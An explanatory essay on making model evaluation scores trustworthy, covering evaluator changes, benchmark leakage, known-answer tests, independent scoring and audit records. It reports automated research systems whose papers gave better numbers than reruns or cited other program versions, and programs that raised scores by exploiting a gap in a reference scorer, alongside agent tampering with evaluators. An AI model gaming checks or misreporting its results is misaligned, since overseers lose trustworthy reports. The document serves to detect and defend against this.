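| New model | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Under the old evaluator, the new model scores only 0.01 higher than the old one. Under the new evaluator, the old model scores 0.08 higher than before, although it hasn't changed. The remaining 0.01 of the reported gain is the interaction, which appears only when both the model and the evaluator change:

0.90 − 0.81 − 0.88 + 0.80 = 0.01

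An interaction arises when an edit to the evaluator raises one model's score more than the other's. For example, the new evaluator might accept "Billing." with a full stop, and the old model might have written 80 correct answers that way while the new model wrote 90.

Dividing the whole 0.10 between the model and the evaluator means assigning the interaction to one of them or splitting it. The model's share is 0.01 if the model changes first and 0.02 if the evaluator changes first. Averaging the two orders gives 0.015 for the model and 0.085 for the evaluator, but reporting the interaction separately is clearer.

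The table doesn't show which evaluator is right. In the full-stop example, the new evaluator is right, so the old model's accuracy was 0.88 and retraining gained 0.02. If the new evaluator skips awkward rows, the old evaluator's scores are right and retraining gained 0.01. To find out which evaluator is right, someone has to read the answers that the two mark differently.

The 0.08 effect of changing the evaluator is exact for these emails because both scripts read the same saved answers. The 0.01 effect of changing the model is much less certain. If the new model fixed 30 of the old model's mistakes and made 20 new ones, the net gain of 10 emails has a standard deviation of about 7.

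Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, used the same arithmetic on systems that judge whether a claim is true and submit evidence for the judgment. A system earns a point only if its answer is correct and its evidence is complete. When they switched to a better source of evidence, the average score of four models rose from 32.41 to 42.02 percent, a gain of 9.61 points. Combining the old answers with the new evidence scored 40.33, a gain of 7.92 points, while combining the new answers with the old evidence scored 32.94, a gain of only 0.53. They crossed answers with evidence rather than models with evaluators, but their study shows that the method takes little extra work once the outputs have been saved.

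Before trusting a crossed table, the company should check that the old evaluator still gives the old predictions 0.80. *ChainCheck* (2026) describes a similar check on language models used as judges. One judge failed because the researchers had added new records to the file. The program sorted records by length and processed them in batches, so the new records changed which old ones shared a batch, and this shifted some of the old scores. The researchers stopped the analysis before looking at any new results.

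### Why leakage needs fresh data

Because even a sound evaluator marks memorised answers correct, a crossed table credits any gain from leakage to the model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how large this error can be. The researchers gave four base models (language models with only their initial training on text) a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. When the researchers marked as wrong every item a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four.

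Neither average is a good estimate of Q. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, which is surely too low, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they may have missed some leaks. Measuring what the model can do requires questions it hasn't seen.

*CoEval* (2026) did this in a small experiment. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with OpenAI's much stronger gpt-4o-mini. On the memorised questions, the small model scored 1.00 and gpt-4o-mini scored 0.845. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 0.74 and gpt-4o-mini scored 0.81. With so few fresh questions, chance could explain gpt-4o-mini's 7-point lead, but not the small model's fall from a perfect score.

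Memorising may not explain all of that 0.26 fall, because the fresh questions may have been harder. Before the extra training, the Qwen model also scored lower on them, at 0.53 instead of 0.625. Subtracting this drop of about 0.10 leaves about 0.16 for memorising. The email company could do the same by scoring last year's model, which can't have seen this year's test emails, on both the suspect set and a fresh one.

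*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that new data can still be contaminated. A question published last week may be a copy of an old exam question that the model saw in training.

### Testing the evaluator with known answers

A known-answer test feeds the evaluator predictions whose score somebody has worked out beforehand. The email company could run these five on its 1,000 test emails:

| Predictions | Correct score | What a different score would reveal |
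|---|---|---|
| The true labels | 1.00 | Lower if the labels and predictions are in different orders |
| Random departments | about 0.10 | About 0.20 if second guesses count |
| Blanks, from an empty model | 0 | 0.80 if the script reads last month's predictions |
| True labels, with 200 blanked out | 0.80 | 1.00 if the script skips blanks |
| True labels, with all 300 long emails misrouted | 0.70 | 1.00 if the script scores only short emails |

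A script that always prints 0.97 fails all five tests. They take seconds, so the company can run them whenever anyone edits `evaluate.py`. They don't involve the model, so they can't detect leakage.

The company should also include unusual answers that deserve a point, such as "Billing." with a full stop, because an evaluator that marks everything wrong would pass the test with blank answers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends testing a checker on answers it should accept as well as answers it should reject.

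The correct score is harder to work out when doing nothing is sometimes the right action. In τ-bench, AI agents handle customers' requests, and the evaluator checks the final state of a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. In some of these, a good agent checks the booking and refuses a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. By contrast, *Anchor* (2026) reports that on all 300 of its tasks, the reference solution earned full reward and doing nothing earned zero.

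Random answers can reveal a similar weakness. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, includes a script that presses random valid keys. The script passed several checks for particular patterns of behavior too easily, so the researchers tightened two, replaced one and dropped another.

*InnoGym* (2025) also checks that a known good solution scores higher than a trivial one, though this can't reveal an error that is the same for every score.

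In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) measured how many faults such tests catch by writing 21 deliberately broken versions of an evaluator and trying each in three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the broken version behaved detectably differently from the working one, and a set of eight checks caught 54 of these. The three misses all involved an evaluator that hid its own crashes, which led the crash check to record "not applicable" instead of a failure. Since Chen chose the faults, 54 out of 57 isn't an estimate of how many unknown bugs the checks would find.

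Chen had already found a real bug in an earlier study. To find a task's correct outcome, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the database afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own program, which uses the result immediately. Chen's harness scored each run again later, when the database held the reference solution's result instead of the agent's, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check. A do-nothing test would have exposed the bug before the study began.

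### Giving the scoring to somebody else

Testing an evaluator doesn't stop the builder from editing it afterwards, so somebody else should do the scoring. In the email company, the separation could work like this:

1. Someone who doesn't build the model writes the evaluator, tests it with known answers and freezes the code.
2. That person collects fresh emails and keeps their labels where the builder can't read them.
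3. The builder submits either the model or a file of predictions.
4. A separate process, under an account the builder can't use, runs the frozen evaluator and computes the score.
5. The process sends the score to the managers directly and tells the builder only what is needed to fix a failed submission.

Submitting predictions is simpler, but the builder then has to see the test emails and could label them by hand. Submitting the model keeps the emails private, but the scorer has to run someone else's code, which might read the labels or connect to outside servers. The scorer should therefore run it in isolation, without access to the labels or the network.

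A builder who sees the score of every submission can tune the model to the private emails without reading them. The company can therefore limit the number of submissions or save a second private set for a single final test.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to AI agents that do automated research. In one task, agents called Workers rewrite a program to use fewer processor cycles, and each Worker can edit only one file. The system runs the finished program in isolation, without network access. A separate trusted process loads the frozen evaluator, checks the program's results on several inputs and computes the metric. The Workers are told that "candidate output is never a score", so printing a low cycle count doesn't improve a program's score. Memorising answers doesn't help either, because the correctness checks use new, unpredictable cases.

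The instructions also forbid tampering, but unlike in the experiments that banned using test labels, the protection doesn't depend on the agent obeying. *Stateless Language Agents* measures how much progress the agents make, so its experiments aren't evidence of how well the boundary would resist a determined attack.

Atinafu and Cohen measured how much such protection slows a run. In their control runs, where the agent edited nothing, locking the evaluator and denying access to the test data added about 2 percent to the median running time, or about 12 minutes on a ten-hour job. With the unscripted agents, locking the evaluator added about 25 to 31 percent, or two and a half to three hours on the same job. They attribute the larger figure to agents evaluating their work more often and to the additional trusted checks. Denying access to the test data without locking the evaluator added only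 a few percent.

These figures come from three small tasks on one type of machine. The proportion should be lower where training takes weeks and scoring takes an hour. For many companies the larger expense will be the time people spend labeling the private emails and maintaining the evaluator.

### Records that travel with the number

The managers would have questioned 0.889 if the metrics file had said "800 correct, 900 scored, 100 skipped". A useful record contains at least four kinds of information:

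- Hashes of the evaluator, the test file, the settings and the model identify what produced the score. The sacreBLEU signature does a similar job for translation scores.
- Raw outputs let somebody else rescore the model without running it again.
- Failure counts show how many rows crashed, timed out or had no readable answer, and whether they counted as wrong.
- Component scores show where a total comes from. In the Quran app's held-out test, for example, they would reveal that one misjudged recording had added half a point to the error.

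*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a standard reporting format for AI agents. A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, including what the agent saw, what it did and how the attempt ended. A rollout card contains these records, the rule used to score them, and a "drops manifest" listing what the rule left out.

A review of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models found that none reported failed or skipped runs next to the main score. The review classified the repositories' scoring methods in 51 entries, because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the code dropped failures without showing a count. In 11, it included them in the score without disclosing it, and in the other 9 it logged them elsewhere.

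Masters and colleagues also rescored published outputs under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2 percent when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3 percent when it meant winning a gold medal. The 20.9-point difference comes from the choice between two legitimate rules, so a reader needs to know which one applied. On τ-bench, switching between graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores changed much less on simpler tests, by 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on GPQA, a set of science questions. Masters and colleagues could use only archives that suited more than one scoring rule, so these figures aren't typical of all benchmarks.

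Good records also make it possible to repair a score. Chen couldn't repeat the 4,320 runs affected by the database bug, because the provider didn't keep fixed versions of the models. But the harness had saved every action, so Chen replayed the actions on a clean database and compared the final states with the correct ones. The success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent, with drops of 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved from first place to third. To check the replay, Chen compared all 33,402 tool responses with the saved ones, and all matched.

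Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't stop anyone from publishing only their best runs or choosing a flattering metric. A company may also be unable to release raw outputs for privacy reasons. The email company's outputs, for example, would contain customers' letters.

### Does the number in the report match the code?

A correct score can still change on its way into a report. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers written by five automated research systems. They reran each paper's submitted program with the official evaluator and compared the result with the number in the paper, allowing for normal variation between runs. Human reviewers then checked every mismatch and confirmed 22 errors:

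| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The paper's number differs from the rerun | 13 |
| The number comes from another version of the program | 4 |
| The paper gives no usable number | 2 |
| The paper and the code use different metrics or scales | 2 |
| The submitted program can't be rerun | 1 |

Nine of the 13 mismatches were within 5 percent, and in all nine the paper's result was better than the rerun's. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Reporting the best of several runs would produce this pattern.

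The four cases in which the reported number belonged to another version of the program came from AI Scientist-v2. In one, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant from a later experiment. The evaluator had scored both programs, so locking it wouldn't have prevented the error. A record tying each score to a hash of its program would have exposed the mismatch.

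The audit itself partly caused some of the mismatches. Two of AI Scientist-v2's programs tuned their settings during the original runs but skipped this step when the auditors reran them. One scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without. The count of 22 is also slightly uncertain. The main results show only 18 failures, and Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to a task that those results exclude because its score depends on the computer's speed. But their list of errors includes two papers by the system DeepScientist on a different task, for which the main results show only one failure.

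None of the errors Meng and colleagues found came from ScientistOne, their own system, which they designed to pass checks like these. Its clean record would be more convincing if an outside auditor had reported it. The errors in the other systems' papers are better supported, since anyone with the code and the evaluator can repeat the comparison. Meng and colleagues didn't estimate how many errors they missed.

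The problem extends beyond final scores. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite results from AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents. In 16 percent of the judgments about individual requirements, the agent's paper appeared to meet the requirement but the code or other files contradicted the paper.

### When the reference itself is wrong

The reference scorer may have bugs too, as one task in the ScientistOne audit shows. The task asks for a way of arranging a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The official evaluator checked the number of rows and characters but not whether each value was still in its proper column. Programs from three systems, including ScientistOne, raised their scores by moving values between columns. DeepScientist's program scored 0.697, and the rerun gave the same number because the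 reference scorer had the same gap. Five language model judges also looked for rule-breaking, but only two flagged DeepScientist's program and one flagged ScientistOne's, so neither counted as a violation.

A known-answer test with deliberately scrambled columns would have caught this mistake. A second scorer also helps if a different person writes it from the task description instead of copying the code. Theorem 19 would require a third scorer to resolve differences between the two, but reading the rows where their scores differ is usually less work than building another scorer.

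A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is correct. The evaluator that rejected "Billing." would have had the same hash every day until somebody fixed it. A hash of `evaluate.py` also doesn't cover the libraries it uses or the data it reads, and Atinafu and Cohen say their benchmark doesn't cover attacks that leave the hashes intact. Hashes are most useful together with known-answer tests. The tests give evidence that one version of the evaluator works, and the hash confirms that this version produced the score.

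Private test sets pose the hardest trade-off. Keeping the labels secret prevents copying, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or recomputing the score. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, keeps its test set private, publishes a leaderboard and releases only sample questions. It acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. Readers have to trust the organisation that runs the test, which may have reasons to prefer one result.

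The organisation can partly solve this problem. It can publish the evaluator's code and the results of its known-answer tests straight away, since neither reveals the private labels. It can also publish a hash of the private test file before anyone submits a model. When it replaces the test set a year later, it can release the old one so that anyone can confirm that the file matches the hash, look for wrong labels and recompute the scores. These outside checks would come a year late, and the organisation would have to keep paying for new test sets. The email company couldn't release its customers' letters even after a year, so it would have to let an outside auditor inspect them on its premises.
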